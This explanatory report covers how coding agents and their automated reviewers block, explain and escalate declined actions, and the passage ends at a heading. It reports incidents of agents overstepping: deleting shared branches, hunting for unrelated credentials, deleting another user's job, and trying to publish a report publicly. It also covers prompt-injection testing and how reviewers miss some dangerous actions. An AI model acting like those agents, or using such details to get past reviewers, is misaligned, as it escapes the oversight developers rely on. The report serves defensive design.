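# How coding agents should tell developers about actions they decline

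## What it means for a coding agent to decline an action

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits code, runs commands and uses other tools over many steps to finish a software task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent in the Cursor code editor. The developer is the person who gives the agent its task and is responsible for the result.

A declined action is a step in a task that the agent does not carry out, either because something outside the model blocks it (a denial) or because the model itself judges it wrong, harmful or outside the request (a refusal). A security rule that blocks a command produces a denial. If the model decides that deleting a folder goes beyond what the developer wanted, that is a refusal. In both cases, the agent has to decide how to handle the missing step, and the developer, who may be busy in another window or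 asleep, has to find out about it.

### The agent loop

Earlier AI programming tools suggested code for a person to accept or reject. A coding agent also runs commands, reads the output and revises its own work, without a person if necessary, as Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sharp Tools*. They observed 19 professional developers who used the Cursor agent to work on 33 open software issues. They point out that the agent's wider scope also demands more of the developer, who may have to follow both its reasoning and its changes to the code.

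The model in a coding agent only produces text, some of which requests actions such as running a test suite or opening a file. Engineers call such a request a tool call, and they call the software around the model that carries it out the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in OpenAI's agent. The harness sends the model the developer's request along with standing instructions, and the model returns either a tool call or a final message. If it returns a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. One request from the developer can lead to hundreds of calls. For example, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code might fix failing tests by running them, reading the errors, searching for the relevant files, reading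 and editing those files, and running the tests again.

Because these calls pass through the harness, the harness can block one. It must then return some text in place of the output, and that text may be the only information the model receives about the blocked call. A bare error message doesn't show whether the cause was a mistyped command, a broken server or a prohibition.

### The actions at issue

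Unless restricted, Claude Code can run any command that the developer could run from a terminal, including commands that nobody wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts several cases from the company's internal log of times its agents overstepped.

In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a codebase. Local branches are stored on one person's machine, while remote branches are on a server that colleagues may share. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. In a second case, an agent hit a login error during a task and, without asking, began to search environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens, which might have been issued for unrelated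 work. In a third case, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been someone else's.

Developers delete branches and look up tokens every day, but the agents lacked authority for these particular acts. A request for malware is different, because the developer has asked for exactly what the agent will not do. Anthropic's post gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: too much initiative, an honest mistake about what a command will affect, instructions that an attacker has planted in something the agent reads, and a model with goals of its own. The company tuned its defences to the first two because its internal testing had produced specific examples of both.

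In a constructed example, the broken import, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a nightly data import that has stopped working. The agent reads the logs and the import script, then tries to connect to the database to diagnose the fault, but its login fails. A configuration file it opened for the repair contains an administrator's credential with far wider rights. With that credential, the agent could connect and probably finish the job. Nobody has authorised or forbidden its use. Unlike the agent in Anthropic's log, this one did not search for tokens, but using the credential would still fit Anthropic's description of excess initiative, which covers credentials that an agent merely happens to find.

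### Where a no comes from

The simplest reason a coding agent declines an action is a fixed limit that someone configured in advance. OpenAI describes two layers of limits in Codex. The sandbox is a technical boundary that controls, for instance, which files the agent can write and whether it can reach the network. The approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask the developer to allow an action, a request known as a permission prompt. Claude Code also has permission rules, and Anthropic says its deny rules apply in every mode. Fixed limits apply regardless of an action's purpose, which makes them predictable but also literal. For example, a rule for commands that begin with `git push` misses the same push with an option between the two words. In the import example, a sandbox might block the agent from the production database entirely, whichever credential it held.

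An automated reviewer is a separate model that allows or denies the agent's proposed actions in place of the developer. It can take the developer's instructions into account. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, Claude Code's reviewer does not treat "clean up the repo" as permission to force-push, which overwrites the shared copy of a branch, but an explicit instruction to force-push that branch is normally enough. Recent versions of Claude Code turn the reviewer on by default in interactive terminal sessions.

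A refusal leaves fewer traces when it comes from the model itself. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists these refusals as standard text responses, so they carry no special code that software could use to count or flag them. A model can also decline by never requesting the tool call. The harness then has nothing to block or record, and the developer learns of the decision only if the model writes about it.

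Finally, the company that provides the model may run a safety filter, a set of classifiers that can cut a response off. Anthropic's interface confusingly labels such a stop a "refusal", although a classifier made the decision, not the model. The interface also returns the stop as a successful response, so monitoring that tracks only error rates will miss it. On the company's Fable models, the filters cover offensive hacking techniques, a good deal of biology and a narrow set of AI development tasks. They check everything the model reads, including files and search results. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* acknowledges that text the developer never typed can therefore set them off. Such a filter might halt the import repair because some other file in the repository resembles attack code, even though the filter isn't meant to judge whether the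 agent may use the administrator's credential.

All of these can look alike to the developer, who sees that the agent stopped or that part of the work is missing, but the remedies differ. A fixed rule changes only when someone edits it, which may take an administrator. If Claude Code's reviewer blocks an action, the developer can often clear the block by naming the exact action in the next message. For a destination that the agent needs throughout the task, Anthropic recommends an entry in a list of trusted infrastructure. A model that refused on its own judgement may answer differently given new information, for instance that the administrator's credential exists for this purpose. If a safety filter caused the refusal, sending the same request to the same model usually brings another refusal, and Anthropic advises trying a different model.

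Developers can easily mistake the source of a rejection. Claude Code's reviewer receives part of the conversation, and that text can trigger the provider's filter, so the reviewer never reaches a verdict. Anthropic now tells developers in its error reference that "This is not a decision about your action", but versions of Claude Code before 2.1.225 returned the same rejection message as for a genuine block. A developer who read that message could reasonably have concluded that the reviewer had judged the action unsafe, and then loosened rules that had nothing to do with the rejection.

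When one company's agent runs on another company's model, a refusal may also come from the model's provider. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, a developer building a work scheduler for an assembly line complained that a prompt consisting only of "hello!" had been blocked. A reply on Cursor's behalf said that the message came directly from Anthropic's filter, which looks at the whole chat and the codebase, and that Cursor could not influence the decision. The wording of a refusal can also obscure its source. In tests of five commercial agents for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), ChatGPT declined to send a harmless email whose text imitated an attack and cited "OpenAI's safety checks", which could mean a filter, a reviewer or the model's own training.

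There is some evidence that the problem goes beyond a few badly worded messages. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 public incidents with Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In 17 of them, a control worked as built, but the person could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. Yan picked the incidents for their detail, so 17 in 30 does not show how common the problem is. The incidents also involve controls that failed to do what people expected, rather than blocks that held. Still, a person who cannot tell which component enforces a limit will also have difficulty tracing a block to that component.

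### What can happen next

After declining an action, the agent can ask the developer to decide, which is known as escalation. It can also take another route to the same goal, leave out one part and finish the rest, or stop. In the import example, the agent could tell the developer that the login failed and ask for a working one or permission to use the administrator's. It might instead reproduce the fault with a sample data file, without the database. It could also repair an error in the script and skip the live test, or hand the whole task back with an account of how far it got.

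Some existing systems already build in versions of this choice. *AC4A* (2026), a research system for controlling what agents can access, has an "ask" mode, in which the agent requests the missing permission, and a "skip" mode, in which it suggests a way around the forbidden resource or asks how to proceed. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, when Codex's automated reviewer denies an action, the agent is told to continue only by a materially safer path, and otherwise to stop and ask. Using a second unauthorised credential would not count as a safer path.

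In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. After 4 of those denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after 3 it stopped to ask the user. The authors caution that the ratios depend on the setting. The snapshot also doesn't count omitted work separately, so it doesn't show whether the safer route always led to the same result or sometimes to a smaller one, which a developer would want to know.

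### Two audiences

Both the agent and the developer need information about a declined action. The agent needs enough to choose its next step: that the block was deliberate, whether the prohibition covers one command or any way of reaching the same outcome, and whether a retry could help. The developer needs to know how the block affects the task and what, if anything, to do about it.

By default, an agent learns very little about a denial. When the security layer in *AgentBouncer* (2026) denies an operation, the tool fails with an ordinary permission error, as though the tool lacked the rights. The system therefore adds a note about the denial to the output the model reads, so that the model can understand the error and avoid the same behaviour later in the run.

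In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks under restrictions that companies commonly impose. The agents met each limit only as a runtime error. Some retried, some looked for another way and some gave up. Under the strictest policy, every agent's completion rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16 to 167 percent. Most of the additional failures were runs that ran out of time or ended in a wrong solution, and few were early stops. Seven of the tasks had no permitted solution, so the best possible outcome was a prompt and honest report of failure. All the restricted runs used bare errors, so the figures measure the effect of the restrictions but don't show how much a clear explanation would have reduced it.

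The developer's part of the message differs from the agent's in content as well as tone. When the provider's filter prevents Claude Code's reviewer from reaching a verdict, the harness tells the agent that nobody has judged the action unsafe and that it should work on other tasks instead of retrying. Anthropic advises the developer to switch to a mode in which a person can approve the action, or to start a new conversation without the material that triggered the filter. Each set of instructions would be of little use to the other reader, because the agent is not supposed to change its own permissions and the developer still wants the blocked step done.

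## How the software blocks an action and tells the agent

Claude Code and Codex both send an agent's riskier tool calls to an automated reviewer before running them. Anthropic and OpenAI have published these designs in some detail, including what the agent receives instead of a blocked call's output and how many denials it takes before the software intervenes. Both companies kept changing the designs during 2026, and some changes affect how much the agent learns from a denial.

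### From tool call to verdict in Claude Code

Anthropic calls its version auto mode. In the design it published in March 2026, a tool call can pass through three tiers. The first is a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text, plus the developer's own permission rules. A call that the list or a rule allows runs at once. The second tier lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without review, since the developer can check those edits later through version control. All other calls, including shell commands, web requests and file operations elsewhere on the machine, go to the reviewer in the third tier.

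Broad permission rules could defeat this arrangement. For convenience, many users had allowed every command that starts with `python`, and a Python script can do almost anything. Claude Code therefore suspends such rules while auto mode is on but keeps narrow ones, such as one for `npm test`. In the current version, Anthropic also excludes certain protected paths from the second tier, so the reviewer checks writes to them even when a rule allows the write.

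The reviewer starts with a fast filter, which gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. A call that passes the filter runs. If the filter flags a call, the reviewer reads the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides. It checks the action against a list of block rules, then a list of exceptions, and finally what the user asked for. The block rules apply to the effect of a command, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer judges the contents of the script. Anything the agent decided on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as an instruction.

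The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations, which might persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and tool output, which might contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic included both, the reviewer did worse on a test set of overeager actions, the company's term for steps that go beyond what the user would approve. When the reviewer saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Anthropic has since given the reviewer the project's standing instructions, which developers keep in `CLAUDE.md`, and now also shows it the state of the repository before commands that would discard uncommitted work.

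As a result, the agent and the reviewer can disagree because they have read different things. Suppose the configuration file in the import example has a comment with an instruction to use the administrator's credential when repairing the import. The agent has read the comment, but the reviewer sees only a request to fix the import and a command that logs in as an administrator. The reviewer would also see the instruction if it were in `CLAUDE.md`. Even without the comment, the verdict is hard to predict, because using the credential would count as overeager, but the default exceptions allow an agent to read credentials from a project's `.env` file and send them to the service they belong to.

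### What the agent gets back

After a denial, the agent keeps working. The harness returns the denial as the result of the tool call, with an instruction to respect the boundary in good faith by looking for a safer path and not trying to get around the block. Anthropic chose this because stopping at every denial would bring back the interruptions that auto mode exists to remove. Continuing also reduces the harm from false alarms, since a mistaken denial usually leads to one retry, whereas ending the session could ruin a long task.

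Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewer denied the attempt, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next.

In March, the agent received the reviewer's reason for a denial. By September, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, most sessions returned only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". By late November, most sessions returned the name of the matched rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". With the fixed text, an agent that is trying to comply has to guess what was wrong, and its next attempt may fail for the same reason. A rule's name narrows this down, but in the case of the report it would not show whether the problem was the content or the destination. A full explanation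 would probably be most helpful to an agent that is trying to comply, but it could also show a manipulated agent which detail to disguise.

The agent can also use the rule's name to judge whether it is worth asking the developer for permission. Anthropic divides the reviewer's block rules into soft ones, which an explicit request from the developer can override, and hard ones, which it cannot. Force-pushing falls under a soft rule, and data exfiltration under the built-in hard one. If an agent asks for permission after a data exfiltration denial, the developer's approval in the conversation does not lift the block. The developer would have to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

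### Codex reviews at the edge of the sandbox

Codex runs actions inside its sandbox without review. When the agent needs to go outside the sandbox, for instance to reach a blocked network address, it has to request approval. Auto-review sends that request to a second Codex agent instead of the developer. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, low-risk and medium-risk requests can proceed where the policy allows them. High-risk requests also need enough authorisation from the user, and the policy denies critical-risk requests outright.

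The Codex reviewer reads more than Claude Code's does. OpenAI gives it a shortened transcript that typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their output. The transcript leaves out the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also make read-only checks, though it rarely does. In the import example, it could therefore take the comment in the configuration file into account, but it could also read a comment put there by an attacker. OpenAI accepts this risk, which Anthropic chose to avoid, in exchange for more context. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testing found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, but they do not describe the method.

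Codex passes the reviewer's written rationale to the agent, with a stronger instruction than it gives for an ordinary sandbox error. The agent must either take a materially safer path or ask the user, and it must not pursue the same outcome by using a workaround, executing the action indirectly or circumventing the policy.

This tells the agent that the denial covers more than one command, but the agent still has to distinguish a safer alternative from a workaround, which can be difficult when both lead to the same result. Suppose the reviewer stops the agent from installing a package from an unknown site. Installing the package from the official registry removes the danger, but downloading the same file from the unknown site with a different program is a workaround. The rationale should help the agent see the difference if it names the site as the problem.

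These details of Codex date from May 2026. Some may have changed since then, because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published its comparison of the two products on 7 August.

### Repeated denials and missing verdicts

If Claude Code's reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the developer gets permission prompts again. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. Codex counts denials within a single turn, which is the agent's work on one message from the developer. After three consecutive denials, or ten among the last 50 reviews, it shows a warning and aborts the turn. A Claude Code user therefore has a specific action to decide on, while a Codex user has to work out what happened before restarting the agent.

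Anthropic introduced its limit as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want. In its current documentation, however, Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks information about the developer's infrastructure. For example, an agent that needs a company storage bucket may get the same denial every time if nobody has listed the bucket as trusted. A developer can usually tell these two situations apart, so handing over to the developer after a few denials makes sense in both.

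An unattended run has nobody to hand over to, so in the March design Claude Code ended the process. By September Anthropic had reversed this so that the blocked action does not run but the agent carries on, and the November documentation describes the same behaviour. An overnight job can now continue after a series of false alarms, but unattended runs have lost a safeguard. Since the reviewer misses some dangerous actions, an agent that keeps trying has more chances to get one through. In November Anthropic also added an optional setting for terminal sessions that makes Claude Code deny any call that would have waited for a permission prompt and lets the turn continue.

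Sometimes a reviewer gives no answer. When Codex's reviewer times out, the action does not run, but Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action is dangerous. Claude Code makes a similar distinction when Anthropic's servers carry out the review. Its denial message gives the cause, if Claude Code can determine one, and tells the agent whether a retry could help. An agent needs a different plan after a real denial but may only need to wait if the reviewer gave no answer, so confusing the two could lead it to abandon a good plan.

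According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code stops the turn if the reviewer responds ten times in a row without a verdict, and an unattended run ends with an error. The same run would have continued after 20 verdicts that its actions were dangerous. This is presumably because a working reviewer still offers some protection, whereas an agent without one can do little beyond reading and editing files.

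### What the developer sees

When Claude Code denies an action, it shows a short notice that gives the type of tool and the name of the matched rule but not the command. To read the command, the developer opens a list of recently blocked actions or finds the call in the conversation, where Claude Code may have folded it into a summary line. When there is no verdict, the developer may see only a dim line under the call.

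Denials are easier to miss when the agent delegates part of a task to a subagent, a helper with its own conversation. Until early November, when Anthropic added a notice, the main view showed nothing if a subagent's call received no verdict. The reviewer also checks a subagent's work after it finishes. If the reviewer finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the subagent's report to the main agent, with a security warning at the top. The developer may depend on the main agent to pass that warning on.

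The Codex app shows reviews to the developer as items with a status such as Approved, Denied or Timed out. An item can also include a risk level and an assessment of whether the user had authorised the action. The rationale and the instruction about workarounds go to the agent. A developer who sees only "Denied" cannot tell whether the agent then gave up, asked a question or tried another approach.

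Security staff may also need to know about a denial. OpenAI (2026) logs approval decisions from its internal use of Codex, along with the original requests, tool results and any network blocks. When a security alert involves Codex, a separate AI system examines these logs and passes its analysis to the security team. The team then has to distinguish real threats from expected behaviour and harmless mistakes. The record of a denied call can help them do this even if the denial didn't affect the developer's task.

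### Kiro adds a third answer

The reviewers in Claude Code and Codex can only allow or deny an action. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, describe a reviewer for Amazon's coding agent that can also ask the developer. Permission rules apply first. If no rule covers an action, a model allows it if it is safe, blocks it if it is unsafe, and asks the developer if it cannot decide. If the model blocks something in three consecutive steps, Kiro starts prompting the developer again and explains why. In one of their examples, the agent tries to print the user's Amazon cloud credentials. The prompt states that the safety check flagged the command, and the developer can allow or deny it once or save the answer as a rule.

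The tools differ in who decides whether to consult the developer about a doubtful action. In Claude Code and Codex, an agent whose action is blocked usually decides whether to try another approach or ask the developer. In Kiro, the software prompts the developer before the agent has to make that choice.

Letting the reviewer ask the user leads to more interruptions. In a one-week sample from inside Amazon, about 30 percent of actions went to the reviewer, which blocked under 1 percent of those and sent about 2 percent to the user, or roughly 60 questions for every 10,000 actions. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, the agent stopped to ask 3 times. The reviewer's option to ask cannot account for the whole gap, because the products and the work differ, and the sandbox alone settled 93 percent of the actions in OpenAI's snapshot. Giri and Raina give no figure for how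 many dangerous actions Kiro's reviewer lets through, so it is unclear how much safety the extra questions add.

### How often the reviewers are right

The published accuracy figures come from the companies that make the reviewers, or from outside testers working with them. In March, Anthropic reported results for the fast filter alone and for both stages together:

| | False alarms among 10,000 real tool calls | Misses among 52 real overeager actions | Misses among 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
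|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removes most of the false alarms but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17 percent is about nine of the 52 overeager actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly took something the user had said as consent. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to force-push.

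Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent, most denials could be mistakes, because dangerous actions are rare. If one call in every 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 calls would contain ten dangerous ones. The reviewer would stop about eight of them, along with 40 harmless calls, so roughly five denials in six would be mistakes. The one in 1,000 is only an assumption, but the example shows why a denial is weak evidence that the agent was doing something wrong. The payroll company Gusto found a denial in about 10 percent of its auto mode sessions. Anthropic treats this as a sign that the reviewer is useful, but it could equally be a sign of false alarms, since the number of correct denials is unknown.

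Anthropic has since reported better results. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the company planted in a study of 1,053 human testers. The safety company Apollo Research also attacked the reviewer with synthetic cases. Anthropic reduced the reviewer's miss rate on those attacks from 12 to 7 percent, partly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public. Both sets of dangerous commands were artificial, so none of these figures measures how often the reviewer misses dangerous commands in ordinary work.

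Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer approved 99.1 percent of a sample of requests that users had approved. Some of the remaining 0.9 percent will be false alarms, and some may be risky requests that a user approved without much thought. The reviewer also caught 90.3 percent of synthetic overeager actions. This result can't be ranked against the 83 percent in Anthropic's March test, because Anthropic's cases came from real sessions. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, manual approval would have interrupted the developer 720 times, while Codex stopped to ask 3 times under Auto-review.

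The only direct comparison comes from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to test both products against instructions planted in material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. These results are weak evidence of how well the reviewers work. With permission checks bypassed, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09 percent, so nearly all of their resistance came from the models. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 19.03 percent with full access, but full access removes both the sandbox and the reviewer, so the test does not separate their effects.

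There is less evidence on how well agents respond to a denial. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex then finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases, which fits the four out of seven in their snapshot. Anthropic says only that Claude usually finds another approach. Neither company reports a comparison of different denial messages, so it is unclear whether agents recover better when given a full rationale than when given only the name of a rule.

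## Deciding whether to ask, find another way or stop

When a coding agent reaches an action that it cannot or should not take alone, every option has a drawback. Asking takes up the developer's attention. Another route may be slower or give a poorer result, and stopping leaves work undone. If nothing technical prevents the action, the agent could also go ahead and risk doing something the developer would have rejected. A reasonable approach is to estimate how serious each drawback would be and choose the option with the least serious one.

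### Horvitz's thresholds

Designers of office software faced a milder version of this choice in the 1990s. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), proposed twelve principles for programs in which either the user or the software can start an action. Under these principles, software that is unsure of the user's goals should weigh the benefits and drawbacks before acting. It should be able to ask about important uncertainties, but it should also consider that a needless question would bother the user.

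Horvitz's test system, LookOut, read emails in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. To choose between acting and doing nothing, Horvitz gave a value, or utility, to each of four outcomes: the system acts or doesn't, and the user wants the service or doesn't. If g is the probability that the user wants it, the expected utility of acting is

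g·u(act, wanted) + (1 − g)·u(act, unwanted)

The expected utility of doing nothing has the same form. The two utilities are equal at one value of g, and the system should act above that threshold. Asking is usually better than acting when the user doesn't want the service, but worse when they do, because they have to answer a needless question. Including the option to ask creates two thresholds, so LookOut did nothing at low probabilities, asked at middling ones and acted at high ones. The thresholds also depend on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so the threshold for opening one should be higher then.

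A user can close an unwanted calendar window with one click, but if a coding agent deletes a shared branch, the loss may be permanent. Horvitz's calculation also has no separate term for the chance that a user approves an action by mistake. This hardly matters for a calendar appointment, but it matters a great deal when a developer is approving shell commands.

### Allowing for careless approval

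Suppose an agent is considering a single action. Let p be the chance that the developer would object to the action if they fully understood it, L the loss if the action is wrong, c the loss from interrupting the developer, and q the chance that the developer catches a bad request when the agent asks. We can measure both L and c in minutes of the developer's time.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected cost is p·L. If it asks, the developer pays c every time, and a bad action still goes ahead with probability 1 − q. Asking is therefore cheaper when

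c + (1 − q)·p·L < p·L

which simplifies to q·p·L > c. In other words, asking beats acting when the loss that the question is expected to prevent exceeds the cost of the interruption. The formula slightly favours asking, because it assumes that the developer never rejects a good action and that rejecting a bad one costs nothing extra.

For example, an action might have a 2 percent chance of being wrong (p = 0.02) and take ten hours to repair if it is (L = 600), so the expected loss from acting is 12 minutes. Interrupting the developer might take ten minutes (c = 10), though the real figure depends on the moment. If the developer catches every bad request (q = 1), asking prevents all 12 minutes of expected loss, so it is slightly better than acting without asking. If q is 0.136, a figure from research on frequent permission prompts, asking prevents only 1.6 minutes of expected loss and still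 takes ten.

| Option | Expected cost in minutes if q = 1 | Expected cost in minutes if q = 0.136 |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 12 | 12 |
| Ask first | 10 | 20.4 |
| Take a reversible route | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The last row assumes that the agent can get the same result in a way that is easy to undo, such as moving files to an archive folder instead of deleting them. It also assumes that this takes three extra minutes and limits the damage from a mistake to five minutes, which gives 3 + 0.02 × 5 = 3.1 minutes.

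A low q makes asking less useful, but the expected loss from acting is still 12 minutes. The inequality compares only asking and acting, so when it doesn't favor asking, the agent should look for a third option. A reversible route is often the best one. Blocking the action is also better than taking it if the developer would lose less than 12 minutes by doing without it or doing it by hand.

The case for a third option gets stronger as the stakes rise. If the loss is 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the expected time lost is 120 minutes from acting and about 114 from asking at q = 0.136. Asking is now better under the formula, but it reduces the expected time lost by only about 5 percent and mostly moves the blame to the developer. A block that delays the work by an hour would lose much less time.

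An agent has to estimate these quantities, and its estimates may be poor. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a similar rule for a model deciding whether to hand a task to a stronger model. In simulations, the rule fails when the model misjudges its own chance of success. It is not yet known whether current models judge this well enough.

The harm from interrupting a developer also depends on what else they have to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. An agent that finds missing information by itself leaves that person free to help the others. In the model, an agent with no other work left should use the number of failed searches to decide whether to search again or ask. An agent can also keep searching after it has asked, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer before the person replies.

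### Applying the rule to the import

In the import example, suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the developer would object to the agent using the administrator's credential it found, and that a mistake would take 300 minutes to fix, mainly to replace the credential and check what the agent touched. The expected loss from using it without asking is 90 minutes. If the developer is attentive (q = 1), asking takes only the ten-minute interruption, so the agent should ask.

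At q = 0.136, asking loses about 88 minutes, hardly better than using the credential without permission. The agent could instead reproduce the fault with a sample data file and leave the live test to the developer. If that test takes the developer 20 minutes and the sample file carries no real risk, this is the better choice unless the developer would catch a bad request about nine times in ten. All of these inputs are guesses, but fairly large changes to them wouldn't alter the ranking at low q.

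The agent can also reduce the risk by asking for less access. If it asks for a login that can only read the import's tables, the harm would be limited even if the developer approved the request without reading it. A request to use the administrator's credential relies much more on the developer's attention.

A low expected loss doesn't give the agent permission to act. If a reviewer has already denied the connection, the agent should compare only asking, finding a safer route and stopping. The loss, L, should include harm to other people, such as the colleagues who run the database, as well as the developer's time.

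### Scope and reversibility in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025), a public document about how its models should behave, requires an agent to work within a scope of autonomy, meaning a shared understanding of what it may do without asking. The scope covers which smaller goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. A product's design can set the scope, as when a developer turns on automatic code edits, or the agent and user can agree on it at the start of a task.

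An agent must stay within this scope even if a step outside it seems to be in the user's best interest. If it can't finish the task within the scope, or if a wider scope would give a much better result, it should tell the user and ask for approval. This rule is stricter than the cost comparison, which would allow an unauthorised action whenever the expected loss was small enough. The strictness makes sense because the agent produces the estimates itself, and an agent focused on finishing could easily underestimate the chance of an objection.

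Few developers list every permitted step, so the agent has to infer some of the scope. OpenAI tells its models not to pursue goals in ways that "aren't directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions". Fixing the import requires reading the logs and editing the script, so the agent needs no further permission for either. It doesn't require administrator access, though that would be useful. The request to "clean up old branches" is a harder case because it clearly covered deleting some branches but may not have covered deleting the shared ones.

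Within the scope, OpenAI wants agents to keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones. They should prefer changes they can undo themselves to changes the user would have to undo. Before an irreversible step, they can make a backup or do a dry run, which shows what a command would do without doing it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, and it offers to archive them instead. Choosing a reversible action makes L smaller in the cost comparison, so the agent can safely do more without asking.

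OpenAI also warns against asking too much. A very narrow scope would make the model repeatedly ask the user to confirm trivial actions, which could lead the user to approve everything automatically. Models should therefore avoid trivial questions and assume that a user wants what a reasonable person would want. When the user's intent is unclear, they should make a safe guess if they can and state the assumption. For example, an assistant planning a business trip writes that it will assume the user prefers non-stop flights, then asks the user to confirm the whole plan once.

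If the agent states its assumption, the developer can read it in a few seconds and still has a chance to correct it. This works well for choices that are easy to reverse, such as the name of a new log file. If the agent had to guess whether the import's dates put the day or the month first, it could state its guess and test it on sample data. Writing thousands of guessed dates to the live database would be riskier, because the developer might not read the assumption until other systems had used the data.

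OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026. The summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists no change to the guidance on scope or side effects, but it mentions a few small changes without describing them. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the guidance on side effects as a set of considerations to balance against finishing the task quickly and effectively. It also describes the Spec as a target that OpenAI's models do not yet fully meet, so tests are needed to show what agents do.

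### Noticing that information is missing

An agent may need to ask for a fact or for permission, and most research so far concerns facts. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 real software issues with complete descriptions and had a language model write shortened versions that left out important details. A second model played the user and could answer questions from the full description. When required to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89 percent of the performance it had with the full description. Asking improved the success rate of every model tested, by up to 74 percent.

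The agents were much worse at deciding whether to ask. In another experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave them either the full or the shortened issue and made questions optional. When told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44 percent of the shortened issues and asked unnecessarily on 8 percent of the full ones. A prompt that called questions critical to success reduced these rates to 18 and 3 percent. With the same prompt, Llama 3.1 70B asked about almost every issue, including 93 percent of the full ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt.

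These models date from 2024 and 2025, but later tests found similar problems. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), agents passed 75 to 89 percent of tasks when they had complete information, but only 4 to 24 percent when they had to decide whether to ask for what was missing. Both missed and unnecessary questions lower the benchmark's score, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on this score improved its questions and its completion rate, so the skill seems at least partly trainable.

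More recent models still rarely ask questions, and many of the questions they ask are unnecessary. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for users with different habits. On the information tasks, where users left out the most requirements, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0 percent) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8 percent) asked a question in more than 5 percent of cases. Across all models, 53 percent of the 609 questions were about something the user had already stated, and 24 percent were about something the user had left out. These weren't coding tasks. The simulated user also often added details that weren't in the original task, so the benchmark is better evidence about what agents ask than about how much the answers help.

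Choosing questions more carefully might reduce both missed questions and unnecessary ones. According to *CONTRA* (2026), coding agents that decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary questions. An earlier method, which writes several candidate programs and asks about the differences between them, asks many unnecessary ones. *CONTRA* filters the possible questions and uses each answer to decide what to ask next or whether to stop asking. It outperformed the other methods with four different coding agents.

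A simpler improvement is for the agent to read the code before it asks. In the *Ambig-SWE* tests, Claude Sonnet 4 did this and asked about four questions per issue. Qwen 3 Coder, when required to ask, asked six and learned only slightly more. Some of its questions were about details it could have found in the code. In the import example, the agent should read the script to find out which tables the import uses, but it has to ask a person whether the administrator's credential is available for this repair.

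### Noticing that permission is missing

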